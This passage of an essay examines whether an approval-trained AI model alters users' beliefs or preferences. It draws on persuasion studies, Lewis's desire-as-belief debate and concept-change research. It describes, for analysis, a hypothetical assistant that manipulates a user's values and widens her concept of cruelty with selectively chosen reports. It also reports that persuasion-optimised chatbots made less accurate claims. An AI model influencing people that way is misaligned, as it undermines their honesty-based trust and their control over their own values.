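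In these experiments a belief changed while an attitude stayed roughly the same. Independence also requires that a preference can change while beliefs stay the same. The prestige effect Ackerberg looked for would have been an example, but he did not detect it.

Even the half of the evidence that the correction studies supply is weaker than it looks. An attitude can survive a correction because it expresses a preference that facts do not affect, but it can also survive because the corrected belief was never a reason for it. Someone who gave fish pain a weight of 20 stopped refusing fish when the probability of that pain was halved. Someone who refuses fish only because she dislikes the taste gives the pain a weight of 0, so she still refuses after the same change, which shows only that the belief was irrelevant to her choice.

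Support for a candidate is a derived preference that can depend on dozens of beliefs. Someone who learned that crime had fallen might still have supported Trump because they wanted his tax cuts. Nyhan and colleagues add that Trump was notorious for exaggerating, so his supporters may have been prepared to excuse it.

Some evidence suggests that relevance matters for immigration too. Sides mentions another study in which a broader set of facts, including immigrants' economic success and linguistic assimilation, did raise support for immigration. In *Informing Voters About Immigration Policy Fosters Pro-immigration Views*, Kustov and Landgrave (2023) suggest that earlier corrections may have failed because they did not supply relevant information. They found that telling people how difficult it is to immigrate legally made them more favourable to open policies.

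But relevance may not explain everything. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, corrected beliefs about Mexican immigrants' use of welfare, which opponents of immigration complain about. The effect on attitudes was again muted. The paper's subtitle mentions motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts", which suggests that people who lose one reason for an attitude may find another.

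Nyhan and colleagues found a similar pattern. Trump supporters who read the fact-check moved their beliefs about crime towards the official figures, but they also rated the article less fair. In the Morning Consult sample, their rating of the accuracy of federal crime statistics fell from 3.0 to 2.7 on a four-point scale. But the researchers found no evidence that people explained the crime trend in politically convenient ways, for instance by crediting tougher policing.

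Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that the attitude may produce the belief. People who oppose immigration for other reasons may give a high estimate of the number of immigrants because it fits their opposition. If so, correcting the estimate would not change the attitude, but changing the attitude would change the estimate. Beliefs and preferences would then be distinct states but fail the test of independence, since an assistant that changed what someone wanted would also change some of her beliefs. The correction studies cannot detect this because they manipulate only the belief.

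Surveys can also miss changes that affect behaviour. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment in which Gerber and colleagues randomly assigned people in Virginia subscriptions to the left-leaning *Washington Post* or the right-leaning *Washington Times* a month before the 2005 election for governor. Their survey found no significant effect on what people knew or on their political attitudes. But people who received the *Post* were about 11 percentage points more likely to report voting for the Democrat. Unless this was due to chance, something that affected their votes had changed, and their answers about beliefs and attitudes didn't reveal it.

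### Conversations that change attitudes

Chatbots have been much more successful than survey corrections at changing political attitudes. In three experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models. The experiments covered 707 political issues, and the researchers told the models which side to argue. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements of opinion on the issue before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

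Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. Telling them to provide facts and evidence increased this to 10.6 points. Moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of values the listener already holds, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. So did deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. About 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

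Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made over 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight instructions to compare, its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. The instructions also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion.

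One of their methods comes close to training an assistant on approval. They built a reward model to predict how far each candidate reply would shift a participant's opinion, and the chatbot used the reply with the largest predicted shift from at least 12 candidates. With the open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points. It also added about one factual claim per conversation, although the reward model was trained to predict only changes of opinion.

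The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This does not show that falsehoods persuade people better than truths, because a model that makes more claims may get more of them wrong. But it is a reason to worry that a system trained to win agreement will not do so honestly.

These results probably differ from those of the correction studies partly because the survey researchers usually corrected a single fact, while the chatbots offered many, picked because they supported one side. A change in attitude is not evidence against a clean separation. If someone comes to support a new railway after a chatbot tells her how many jobs it will create, but she cares about jobs exactly as much as before, only a derived preference has changed, as with the lottery ticket.

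However, the experiments do not show that this happened. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with opinions, which they variously call beliefs and attitudes, and a participant could come to agree because the conversation made jobs seem more important to her. To distinguish this from a change in her estimate of the number of jobs, one could ask her, before and after the conversation, what she would think of the railway if it were certain to create 10,000 jobs and if it were certain to create none. If only her estimate had changed, both answers should stay the same, just as the person in the fish example asked for the same $15 to eat fish that definitely felt pain. Nine minutes is also a short time to change what someone wants for its own sake, so these results are little evidence about the effects of months of conversation.

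Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 Americans to judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, each before and after reading a reply from an AI system. Participants gave the probability that each factual claim was true and said how far they agreed with each opinion. Judgments changed most overall after detailed replies in a moderately confident tone. The size and direction of the change also depended partly on whether people were judging a factual claim or an opinion.

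This shows that the two kinds of judgement can respond differently to the same sort of influence. But the factual claims and the opinions were about different subjects, so the experiment cannot show whether a change in someone's factual belief caused a change in her opinion. It is also unclear whether some of the opinions express preferences or beliefs. Wu and colleagues give the fairness of a policy as an example of a subjective judgement. A person who moves her slider towards agreeing that a policy is fair may have come to like the policy more, or to believe something about fairness.

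## Beliefs about what is good

When someone comes to see a policy as fair, it can be unclear whether their beliefs or their preferences have changed. The same doubt arises whenever one person persuades another on a moral question. Suppose a woman has always eaten fish and has always thought that fish probably feel pain. An argument then persuades her that it is wrong to cause an animal pain for a meal one could easily do without. She has learned nothing new about fish, but she has a new evaluative belief, meaning a belief that something is good, bad, right or wrong. She also seems to have a new aversion, since fish dinners no longer appeal to her.

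An assistant trained to win approval for fish dinners might argue the opposite, that an animal's pain does not matter morally. If this persuaded the person who refused the dinner, the weight she puts on fish pain could fall from 20 to 10. It isn't obvious whether the assistant would have broken a rule about honesty, a rule about leaving people's values alone, or both.

### The Humean view and its rival

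Hume argued that beliefs and desires are distinct states with no necessary connection between them, even in a perfectly rational person. A Humean can explain the new aversion in two ways. Perhaps the woman always wanted to avoid doing wrong, and learning that eating fish is wrong gave her a derived preference against it, much as learning the winning number changed which lottery ticket the chooser wanted. Or perhaps the argument also affected her feelings by making her picture the fish's suffering, and so changed a basic preference.

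Anti-Humeans think that a belief about what is good can be enough by itself to move someone to act. The philosopher David Lewis, a Humean, describes a case that seems to support them. In Lewis (1999), *Desire as belief*, a reprint of a 1988 paper, a philosophy department must choose between two candidates for a job. Neiss is your affable old friend. Meane is nothing like that, but is slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good, all things considered, and it looks as if a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are "warm", in that we take pleasure in the prospect of fulfilling them, while others are "cold". On his view, you vote for Meane out of a cold desire to hire the best candidate.

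Lewis also gave the anti-Humean view a precise form, so that he could test it. Let A be any proposition, and let A° (pronounced "A halo") be the proposition that A would be good. Let V(A) be how much a person desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1. The desire-as-belief thesis holds that a rational person desires A exactly as much as she believes that A would be good:

V(A) = P(A°)

Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, stress that this is a claim about rationality, not about how people's minds work. A Humean could therefore accept it by holding that beliefs and desires are distinct states that a rational person keeps aligned. But if the thesis is true, nobody can change what a rational person desires without changing what she believes to be good. Her beliefs and preferences would then fail the test of independence if we counted evaluative beliefs as beliefs.

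### Lewis's argument

Lewis argued in 1988, and more simply in 1996, that the thesis conflicts with the standard account of how a rational person learns. Let A be the proposition that the woman's office canteen stops serving fish. The thesis has to hold at all times, so it must hold both before and after she learns that A is true. Writing V_A for her desires after she learns A, we have:

V(A) = P(A°)

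V_A(A) = P(A° | A)

Lewis adds a premise that his critics call Invariance. It holds that learning that A is true does not change how much she desires A:

V_A(A) = V(A)

Together these imply that P(A° | A) = P(A°), so her beliefs about whether the canteen will stop serving fish must be independent of her beliefs about whether that would be good. This could easily be true at the start. Suppose she gives each proposition a probability of 0.5 and sees no connection between them.

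Now a cynical colleague, whom she trusts completely, tells her that the canteen will stop serving fish unless stopping would be good. She learns that "A or A°" is true, which rules out the possibility that both are false and leaves the other three possibilities equally probable.

| Possibility | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| The canteen drops fish, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
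| The canteen drops fish, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The canteen keeps fish, though dropping it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The canteen keeps fish, and dropping it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her probability that dropping fish would be good is now 2/3, because this is true in two of the three remaining possibilities. But if the canteen does drop fish, only the first two rows are left, so P(A° | A) is still 1/2, and A° is no longer independent of A. According to the thesis, she now desires the change to degree 2/3 but would desire it only to degree 1/2 once she learned that it was going to happen, which violates Invariance.

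The thesis conflicts with the rules of learning, and Lewis thought we should give up the thesis. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that replacing equality with near-equality or proportionality does not help, because the two probabilities can differ greatly and either can be the larger. The thesis holds only in trivial cases, such as when she is already certain whether the canteen will drop fish.

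Lewis accepted Invariance because he thought of desiring A as valuing the various detailed ways in which A might be true. A full description of each way includes what is good, so a person's own opinions about what is good cannot affect its value. His example is a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer terribly for ever. Lewis says he has to value this possibility highly, because in it pain is good by stipulation. His actual opinion that pain is not good only makes him think the possibility extremely improbable.

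### Wanting what one already has

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance. In Jeffrey's framework, any proposition that is certain has a desirability of 0. So once the woman is certain that the canteen will stop serving fish, that proposition has a desirability of 0, however much she wanted it before. Suppose she first gives it a probability of 0.5, and values its truth at 1 and its falsehood at −1. If her probability rises to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the values become 0.2 and −1.8, because their probability-weighted average must remain 0 (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1.8) = 0).

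This makes sense if desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. Someone who is almost sure of surviving the day will not be thrilled to hear that she will, but would be devastated to hear that she won't. It also fits how economists measure desire, by what a person would give up to get something, because nobody pays for what she already has. Bradley and Stefánsson find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that people desire only what they lack.

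They also answer Lewis's reason for accepting Invariance. A possibility described as fully as he requires would have to include a claim about its own goodness, and they see no reason for an anti-Humean to believe in such self-evaluating propositions. One can accept that it would be good if it rained tomorrow without accepting anything about whether it would be good for that to be good.

However, the change from 1 and −1 to 0.2 and −1.8 only moves the zero point. The gap between the canteen's dropping fish and keeping it is 2 in both cases, and the woman still prefers that it drop fish. Bradley and Stefánsson make this point themselves, to reassure people who think the ranking of possible worlds is objective. Lewis could therefore restate his argument on a scale with a fixed zero. *Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams 2010) does this by holding fixed the value of each complete outcome.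 The desirability of A then depends only on those values and on how probable each outcome is given A. Learning A does not change those probabilities, so Invariance follows and no longer has to be assumed. The objection to Invariance is right about desire as news value, but it seems less damaging to Lewis if the question is how the woman ranks the options.

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, suggest changing the measure of desire instead, to the one used in causal decision theory. That theory weights each outcome by how probable it would be if A were brought about, rather than by how probable it is given the news that A is true. Learning A can change these weights, so Lewis's proof fails as he stated it. Williams shows that a version of the proof still works on the most common formulations of causal decision theory, for people who already know the relevant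 chances or what depends causally on what. He finds one formulation on which it does not work, but argues that this one has problems of its own.

### Separating facts from values

The colleague's news was odd because it mixed a fact about the canteen with a judgement about what is good. Williams doubts that every such proposition could be all that someone learns. Even if rational people always learn by Bayes's rule, it doesn't follow that they could learn any proposition at all and remain coherent.

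Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, turn a similar thought into a model. They represent each possible world as a pair, consisting of a factual state and an evaluative state. The factual state might contain all the physical facts, and the evaluative state all the facts about what is good. They then require that the probability of a world be the product of the probabilities of its two parts:

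P(world) = P(factual state) × P(evaluative state)

Under this condition, purely factual news never changes a purely evaluative belief. If A is purely factual and A° purely evaluative, they are independent and stay so after any factual learning. Desire-as-belief and Invariance are then consistent. Lewis's "A or A°" no longer creates a conflict between them, because it is neither purely factual nor purely evaluative. Bradley and List add that when news links A and A°, we should expect a person's evaluation of A to change on learning A, so there is little reason to insist on Invariance.

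Under the model, the fish dinner would raise two uncertain questions instead of one. Suppose the woman assigns a probability of 0.4 to fish feeling pain and 0.5 to an animal's pain mattering morally. Her probability that the dinner involves pain that matters is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A biologist could halve this by convincing her to halve the first probability, and a philosopher could do the same with the second. An assistant could still influence her in two separate ways, much as in the original example, but both would change her beliefs. The distinction between beliefs and preferences would become a distinction between factual and evaluative beliefs.

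The claim that the canteen should stop serving fish mixes value and fact, because it depends partly on whether fish feel pain. Bradley and List accept that some value judgements are mixed in this way. They think the least objectionable version of the thesis applies only to outcomes that specify every relevant fact. The standard account of basic preferences has the same restriction.

But the product rule is a strong condition, and people often violate it. If the woman hears that a friend whose moral judgement she respects has given up fish, she learns only a fact about her friend, but that fact may reasonably raise her probability that eating fish is wrong. People also bend their standards to suit what they expect. Bradley and List imagine an athlete who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump, and who therefore prefers that the true standard of athletic merit favour jumpers. If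 he expected to do well in the 100 metres, he might prefer that it favour sprinters. Similarly, someone who expects to go on eating fish has a motive to hope that fish pain doesn't matter, and her judgement may well follow. The model therefore shows only that the thesis can be true of some coherent person, which doesn't establish that it is true of people in general.

Some logicians already build the thesis into their models. In de Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2024), *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)*, an agent desires something exactly when it has an explicit belief that this thing leads to a reward. The model doesn't store desires separately, so the only way to change what an agent wants is to add or remove a belief. A footnote leaves for future work the question of when the framework avoids Lewis's problem.

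### What "A would be good" could mean

Lewis's proof assumes that A° stays the same proposition while the person's beliefs change. Hájek and Pettit deny that it must. On the theory that G. E. Moore called subjectivism, someone who says that A is good expresses the belief that she approves of A. The content of her belief that A is good then depends on her own state of mind, just as what "I am hungry" means depends on who says it and when. When the colleague's news changes her probabilities, it may also change which proposition A° is, and Lewis's calculation does not cover that case.

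Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. If the woman desires to degree 2/3 that the canteen drop fish, we can always find some proposition to which she gives probability 2/3, such as that a die will land on four or less. Matching her desire to that proposition would satisfy the equation, but it would not show that she desires things because she believes them to be good. Hájek and Pettit answer that we can demand more of A° than a matching number, and that subjectivism supplies a proposition with a real connection to her attitudes.

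A more familiar difficulty is that subjectivism makes moral disagreement hard to understand. If the woman says that eating fish is wrong and her brother says that it isn't, each only reports an attitude, and both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit suggest that the two can still argue usefully if they assume that their minds work alike, so that a difference in attitude is a sign that one of them has made a mistake. This explains why they would bother to talk, but the assumption may be false of any particular pair.

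According to subjectivism, a person believes that eating fish is wrong because she disapproves of it, so an assistant could change the belief only by changing her disapproval or misleading her about her own attitudes. Hájek and Pettit also describe a theory of this kind that doesn't have this consequence. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can hold that the right action for a person is the one that produces the most good according to her own probabilities. Which action is right then depends on her factual beliefs, but what is good does not depend on her.

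Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, argues that Lewis's argument is unsound even if we grant Invariance. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It would obviously be good if H were true and not good if H were false, so the thesis gives H a desirability of 1 and its negation a desirability of 0. By the rule that desirabilities are averages, a proposition that is certain to be true has a desirability of P(H). Once the woman learns A, A is itself certain, so its desirability is P(H | A). By Invariance, it must have had that desirability all along. It follows that:

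P(A°) = V(A) = P(H | A)

Her belief that A would be good is therefore her conditional probability that things are good, given A. Conditioning on A a second time makes no difference, so independence holds automatically. Campbell concludes that Lewis begged the question by drawing A and A° as two ordinary, overlapping propositions.

The derivation seems right, but Lewis could draw the opposite conclusion from it. He had argued in 1976 that no proposition can have a probability that always equals a given conditional probability, whatever the person learns. If so, no proposition A° can do what Campbell's result requires, and the thesis fails. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave, and that the 1976 result is controversial. But the table above already shows the difficulty. If the woman can hear news about A°, as she can about the canteen, then her probability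 for it can differ from her conditional probability. Campbell has shown that nobody can accept both the thesis and the table. Someone who keeps the thesis has to explain how "A would be good" can still be something the woman believes.

### Degrees of goodness

Bradley and Stefánsson think the simple thesis is false for a reason unrelated to learning. Suppose two of your friends, Ann and Bob, are about to drown. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so the thesis implies that you desire this to a degree close to 1. You also want to save both friends about twice as much as you want to save only one. The thesis then requires a probability close to 2 that saving both would be good, which is impossible. If you were 90 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good and 95 per cent sure that saving both would be good, the thesis would imply that you want to save both only about 5 per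 cent more. If six friends were drowning and you wanted to save all of them about six times as much as any one, your probability that saving any one would be good could be no higher than about one in six.

The example works because the simple thesis measures only how sure a person is that something is good, and not how good she thinks it is. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a thesis without this defect. Let G_i be the proposition that the world is good to degree i. A rational person desires A to the degree that she expects the world to be good if A is true:

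V(A) = Σ i × P(G_i | A)

Suppose the woman thinks that if the canteen drops fish, the world will be good to either degree 6 or degree 2, and she finds these equally likely. She then desires the change to degree 4. You can be nearly certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain that saving both would be twice as good. Lewis's argument does not apply, because the probabilities are already conditional on A, so learning A does not change them.

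Bradley and Stefánsson show that once a person sorts worlds by how good they are, Broome's formula follows from Jeffrey's. It therefore can't conflict with Jeffrey's, but it also establishes less than an anti-Humean might hope. Broome holds that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. They disagree about what makes a world good to degree 6. Humeans think this ultimately depends on what people desire, and anti-Humeans deny it. The formula can't be used to determine whether the assistant changed the woman's beliefs or her preferences when it persuaded her that fish pain doesn't matter, because that depends on the same disagreement. Williams adds that many people want a belief such as "it would be good to give this money to charity" to motivate by itself, whereas Broome's thesis starts from the goodness of complete outcomes.

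Lewis discussed a thesis similar to Broome's, in which one proposition about objective goodness plays the same part for everyone. Campbell notes that Lewis called it comparatively unproblematic and did not try to refute it. It implies that rational people with the same evidence and the same starting probabilities must all want the same things, which few Humeans would believe. Nissan-Rozen (2015) criticizes Broome's version in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, presenting a proof that it can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

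Lewis's argument seems to rule out the simple equation if A° is an ordinary proposition and desire has a fixed scale. It does not rule out every close connection between judging something good and wanting it. Whether the woman's new aversion counts as a change of belief depends on what evaluative beliefs are about, which decision theory does not specify.

### Errors about value

Suppose first that there are facts about what is good that do not depend on what anyone wants. The researcher Wei Dai compares this case to mathematics. It would be strange to say that mathematicians' beliefs will change over time and that they have preferences about how. Many of them would object that they want true beliefs about mathematics, and that their preferences about how their beliefs change are only their best guesses about how to reach the truth. If values are like this, someone whose values change may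 have made a mistake, like someone who comes to believe a false mathematical claim.

This undermines the usual reason for keeping the two incentives apart, that no experiment could show that a weight of 10 on fish pain was wrong. A mathematical claim can be false even though no experiment could refute it. If there are facts about value, 10 may also be wrong, and an assistant that argued for it with a fallacy would mislead her in much the same way as one that gave her false information about the nerves of fish. A rule about honesty would then cover at least some changes in people's values.

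The rule would be harder to enforce in ethics than in mathematics, because mathematicians mostly agree on what counts as a proof and there is no comparable agreement about ethics. An observer could catch the assistant in a contradiction or a bad inference, but would have no agreed standard for checking how much weight it gives to fish pain.

Now suppose there are no such facts. Expressivists hold that calling something wrong expresses an attitude towards it. Williams notes that an expressivist might say that believing something to be good is just valuing it in a certain way. If so, persuading the woman that fish pain doesn't matter is the same thing as changing what she values. The rule about values applies, and the rule about honesty applies only to any false factual claims the assistant made. Subjectivism gives nearly the same result, except that she can be wrong about what her own attitudes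 are.

People who make moral judgements may also be trying to state facts when there are none to state. Lewis thought that if desire-as-belief were true, some claims about what is good would presumably be true. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that all such claims might be false, much as "the present king of France is bald" is false because France has no king. If they were all false and desire-as-belief were true, a rational person who knew the truth about value would desire nothing. The woman would also have been mistaken both before and after the assistant persuaded her, so we could not use accuracy to tell a welcome change of values from an unwelcome one.

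Dai thinks the potential loss also depends on which view is right. If people have true values and come to act on false ones, the loss could be very large, but if they only have preferences about how their values should change, values that develop in an unwanted way are at least still theirs. He argues that we cannot yet be certain which view is correct, and that it is a mistake to describe the problem as though the second were known to be true. The same caution applies to a designer who classifies every change in a person's moral views as a change in preferences, because doing so takes a position in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are.

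### Judging without wanting

Even if evaluative beliefs are real beliefs, people do not always want what they judge to be good. Adrian Piper makes this point in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* against the anti-Humean whom Lewis invented. Someone can sincerely believe that a fair redistribution of wealth would be good but want to keep her own unfair share, or think it would be good to trade in her 1956 Volkswagen but want to keep it for ever. She can also believe that a life of sloth would be bad and want to live it. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980), a paper about acting against one's better judgement, also rejects the principle that anyone who judges it better to do one thing than another wants to do it more.

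These are everyday examples rather than experimental findings, and they can be disputed. One could say that the Volkswagen's owner does want to trade it in, but that this desire is cold and her warm attachment to the old car is stronger. This reply keeps the link between judging and wanting only by assuming a desire whenever someone makes a judgement. Piper makes a similar complaint about the Humeans, Lewis's own side. Lewis says that Humeans may use "desire" for any state that moves us, and admits that this could make their view trivially true.

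A defender of desire-as-belief can also say that the thesis concerns only rational people, and that the owner of the Volkswagen is not fully rational. Bradley and Stefánsson give this reply, adding that the thesis would be too easy to refute if it were about ordinary people. But an assistant that plans meals deals with ordinary people. One of them may be convinced that eating fish is wrong and still enjoy it, and her judgement and her appetite can then change separately. If asked, she may say she doesn't approve of tonight's dinner, but an assistant that counts how often she finishes the plate will record that she does.

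## Preferences stated in concepts that a person may revise

A person can keep a preference, in the same words, while changing what she takes those words to cover. Suppose a woman wants no cruelty in the production of her food. As a child, she counted only deliberate torment as cruel. Later she also counts keeping hens in small cages, and later still, leaving fish to suffocate on a trawler's deck. Someone who takes a job in a slaughterhouse might instead come to count fewer things as cruel. Both would sincerely say at every stage that they are against cruelty. This is concept revision, a change in what a person counts as falling under a concept.

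It adds a third quantity to the sum for the fish dinner. Let C be the set of deaths she counts as cruel, and let P(d) be her probability that the fish died in way d. If the meal itself is worth 5 to her and cruelty costs 20, then:

EU(dinner) = 5 − 20 × Σ P(d), for all d in C

Suppose she knows that this fish suffocated. The dinner is worth 5 if C excludes suffocation and −15 if C includes it. Moving suffocation into or out of C changes the dinner's value by 20, although her probabilities and the weight of 20 stay the same.

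Sometimes a change in belief or preference explains such a move. She may always have counted needless pain as cruel and only now have learned that suffocation hurts fish, in which case her belief changed. Or she may have started to mind what happens to fish and then used the word "cruel" to express it, in which case her preference changed. But psychologists have also changed which cases people count as examples of a concept without obviously changing their beliefs or preferences.

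### Dots, faces and research proposals

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed Harvard students a long series of items and asked whether each one fit a concept. For some students, the researchers made instances of the concept rarer as the series went on.

| Question | Students | Items | Share of instances at first | Share at the end |
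|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dot blue? | 21 | 1,000 | 50% | 6% |
| Is this person a threat? | 48 | 800 | 50% | 6% |
| Should researchers be allowed to run this study? | 84 | 240 | 33% unethical | about 4% unethical |

The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and "instances" means dots from the blue half of the range. When these became rare, students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw equal numbers from both halves throughout did not change how they judged the dots. The faces came from a computer-generated range of 60, and students began to see more of them as threatening when threatening faces became rare.

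For the third question, students acted as research ethics reviewers and judged proposals that other people had already rated. In one clearly unethical proposal, researchers would ask participants to lick frozen human faeces. In an ambiguous one, researchers would give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a natural remedy for itching. As the clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

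*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (Devine, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) repeated Levari and colleagues' dot and proposal experiments with 60 younger and 60 older adults. When blue dots became rare, more participants called a dot blue if its colour was one-third of the way from purple to blue. Between the first 200 trials and the last 200, the share who did so rose from 19 to 73 per cent among younger adults and from 30 to 58 per cent among older adults. In the proposal experiment, only the younger adults' shift was statistically significant.

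Levari and colleagues also tried to prevent the shift, though only with dots. In one study, they told students that blue dots would become less common, but the students' concept of blue widened anyway. In another, they told some students to answer the same way if they saw a dot again, and gave others the same instruction plus the chance of a $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants. The coefficient measuring the shift was 22.0 without any instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone, and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus. The bonus reduced the shift but did not remove it. However, a small chance of winning $10 is a weak incentive, and people might try harder to be consistent about ethics than about dots.

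The shift also works in reverse. When the researchers raised the share of blue dots from 6 to 50 per cent, students called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

### What changed in the students

The description of the itching plant contains the same facts whether a student reads it early or late in the series, so no student learned anything about the plant that would have justified a different answer. They all still wanted to reject unethical proposals.

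An assistant could use this to make the fish dinner acceptable to the woman by regularly sending her true reports about much worse treatment of animals, until suffocation on a trawler no longer struck her as cruel. It would have told her nothing false, and she would still oppose cruelty and give it a weight of 20. This is an extrapolation, since Levari and colleagues tested the narrowing of a concept only with dots, but it shows how an influence could fall outside both rules.

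One could still try to classify the shift as a change of belief, because some words are relative. Levari and colleagues say that a shopper should count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones become scarce. If a student took "unethical" to mean "among the worst things researchers propose", her rule would have stayed the same, and only her belief about what researchers propose would have changed.

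Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, is a precise version of this idea. According to the theory, people judge an item partly by its position between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among all the items they have seen. At first, a dot 40 per cent of the way from purple to blue is bluer than 40 per cent of the dots, so it scores 0.4 on both measures. Once only 6 per cent of dots come from the blue half, it is bluer than about 75 per cent of them. If both measures count equally, its overall score rises to about 0.58, and someone who calls a dot blue when it scores above 0.5 will now call this one blue.

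*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a 2025 critical review and modelling study by Albrecht and Spektor, reports evidence for this account. When Levari later extended the range of the rare category so that the ambiguous items kept their relative position, the shift shrank or disappeared. But the account describes how people judge, which may differ from what they mean. Students told to treat each dot the same way knew that "blue" was not supposed to be relative, yet their judgments still shifted.

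*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a false belief may be involved. Lyu and colleagues had people judge online whether dots were blue or purple, and reduced the share of blue ones from 50 to 10 per cent. Only some were told after each answer whether it was correct. Among the 51 people whose data were analysed, the concept of blue widened in those without feedback, as before, but narrowed in those with it. Lyu and colleagues think that people without feedback notice they are answering "blue" less often, wrongly suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate. They think that people with feedback become stricter because they notice that most of their mistakes come from calling purple dots blue.

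On this explanation, people changed their belief about how many blue dots there were, which gave them no good reason to reclassify any particular dot. The explanation also seems incomplete, since the students who knew in advance that blue dots would become rare shifted too. Lyu and colleagues found the same reversal with a range of rounded and bumpy shapes, except that people who had already done the task with feedback did not widen their concept afterwards.

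Feedback requires someone who already has the right answers. Lyu and colleagues write that the experimenters define "blue" when they give feedback, and that without it people can define the word as they see fit. Before correcting the woman's concept of cruelty, an observer would have to decide where its boundary should be.

Perhaps the students' concepts did not change. Devine and colleagues describe a model by Robert Wilson in which each answer depends on the present item, recent items and recent answers. Recent items push a person towards the opposite category, while recent answers make her more likely to repeat them. The older adults repeated their answers more when judging dots, which may be why they shifted less. If the effect of recent items fades quickly, a student who rejects the itching plant is briefly misapplying a standard that she still has, and she might admit this if she saw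 an earlier proposal beside it.

Albrecht and Spektor say it is still unclear whether the change lasts or depends on what a person has just seen. Devine and colleagues note that the effect was smallest for the research proposals, which came about five seconds apart, whereas the dots came less than a second apart. People often make moral judgements days or months apart. But the effect seems to be more than a habit of pressing one key. In the study summarised in the conference abstract *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, people only rated how similar colours were, with no categories to choose between, yet their ratings also changed when 90 per cent of the colours came from one category.

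The effect is not universal either. Ammalainen and Eppinger report in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that people who see fewer overweight bodies start to judge some average bodies as overweight, but that some people, particularly older adults, do not. Albrecht and Spektor add that researchers have found the shift for women's bodies but not for men's, which suggests that social expectations also matter. They trained a small neural network on a similar sequence, and it shifted in the opposite direction, recognising all the items in the common category but only 61 per cent of those in the rare one. A system that learns a concept from labelled examples could therefore narrow the concept while the person it serves is widening it.

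The evidence for such shifts is strong for judgements of coloured dots and weaker for ethical judgements. But even a temporary shift can lead the woman to approve a dinner that she would have refused an hour earlier.

### What a word refers to

We could assess the woman's revision more easily if we knew what her word "cruelty" referred to beforehand. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the world helps determine what words refer to. People in 1750 knew no modern chemistry, but on Putnam's view their word "water" already referred to H₂O, because they used it for the liquid in their lakes and anything else of the same kind. He imagined a distant planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition. A visitor from Earth in 1750 who called it water would have been mistaken, although he could not have worked that out from what he knew.

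This also applies to what people want. If the visitor wanted a glass of water and drank the other liquid, he would feel satisfied without having got what he wanted. Suppose that "cruelty" works the same way and refers to whatever the clear cases have in common, such as needless suffering. Then when the woman starts to count suffocation as cruel, she corrects a mistake about what she was against all along. Her preference stays the same and a belief changes, so a rule about honesty would cover an assistant that misled her about whether suffocation is cruel.

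The rival view is that a person's own criteria fix what her words refer to. If the woman once counted only deliberate torment as cruelty, suffocation on a trawler was not cruel in her sense, and she made no mistake in ignoring it. When she adopts new criteria, she still says "I want no cruelty" but now wants something different, so this looks more like a change of preference.

Putnam's view is most persuasive for substances and species, which have a hidden nature for scientists to discover. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued in the early 1990s that moral words behave differently. They imagined people on another planet who use "wrong" much as we do, but whose use of it tracks different features of actions. If "wrong" worked like "water", they and we would be talking about different things. Yet we would seem to be disagreeing. "Cruel" is partly a description and partly a condemnation, so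 it isn't clear that either view fits it completely.

The redefinition of death shows how much can depend on the choice. Doctors traditionally declared a person dead when heartbeat and breathing had stopped for good. Ventilators then let doctors keep a patient's heart beating after the whole brain had permanently stopped working. In 1968, a Harvard Medical School committee proposed treating such patients as dead. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1981, a model law for American states, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain.

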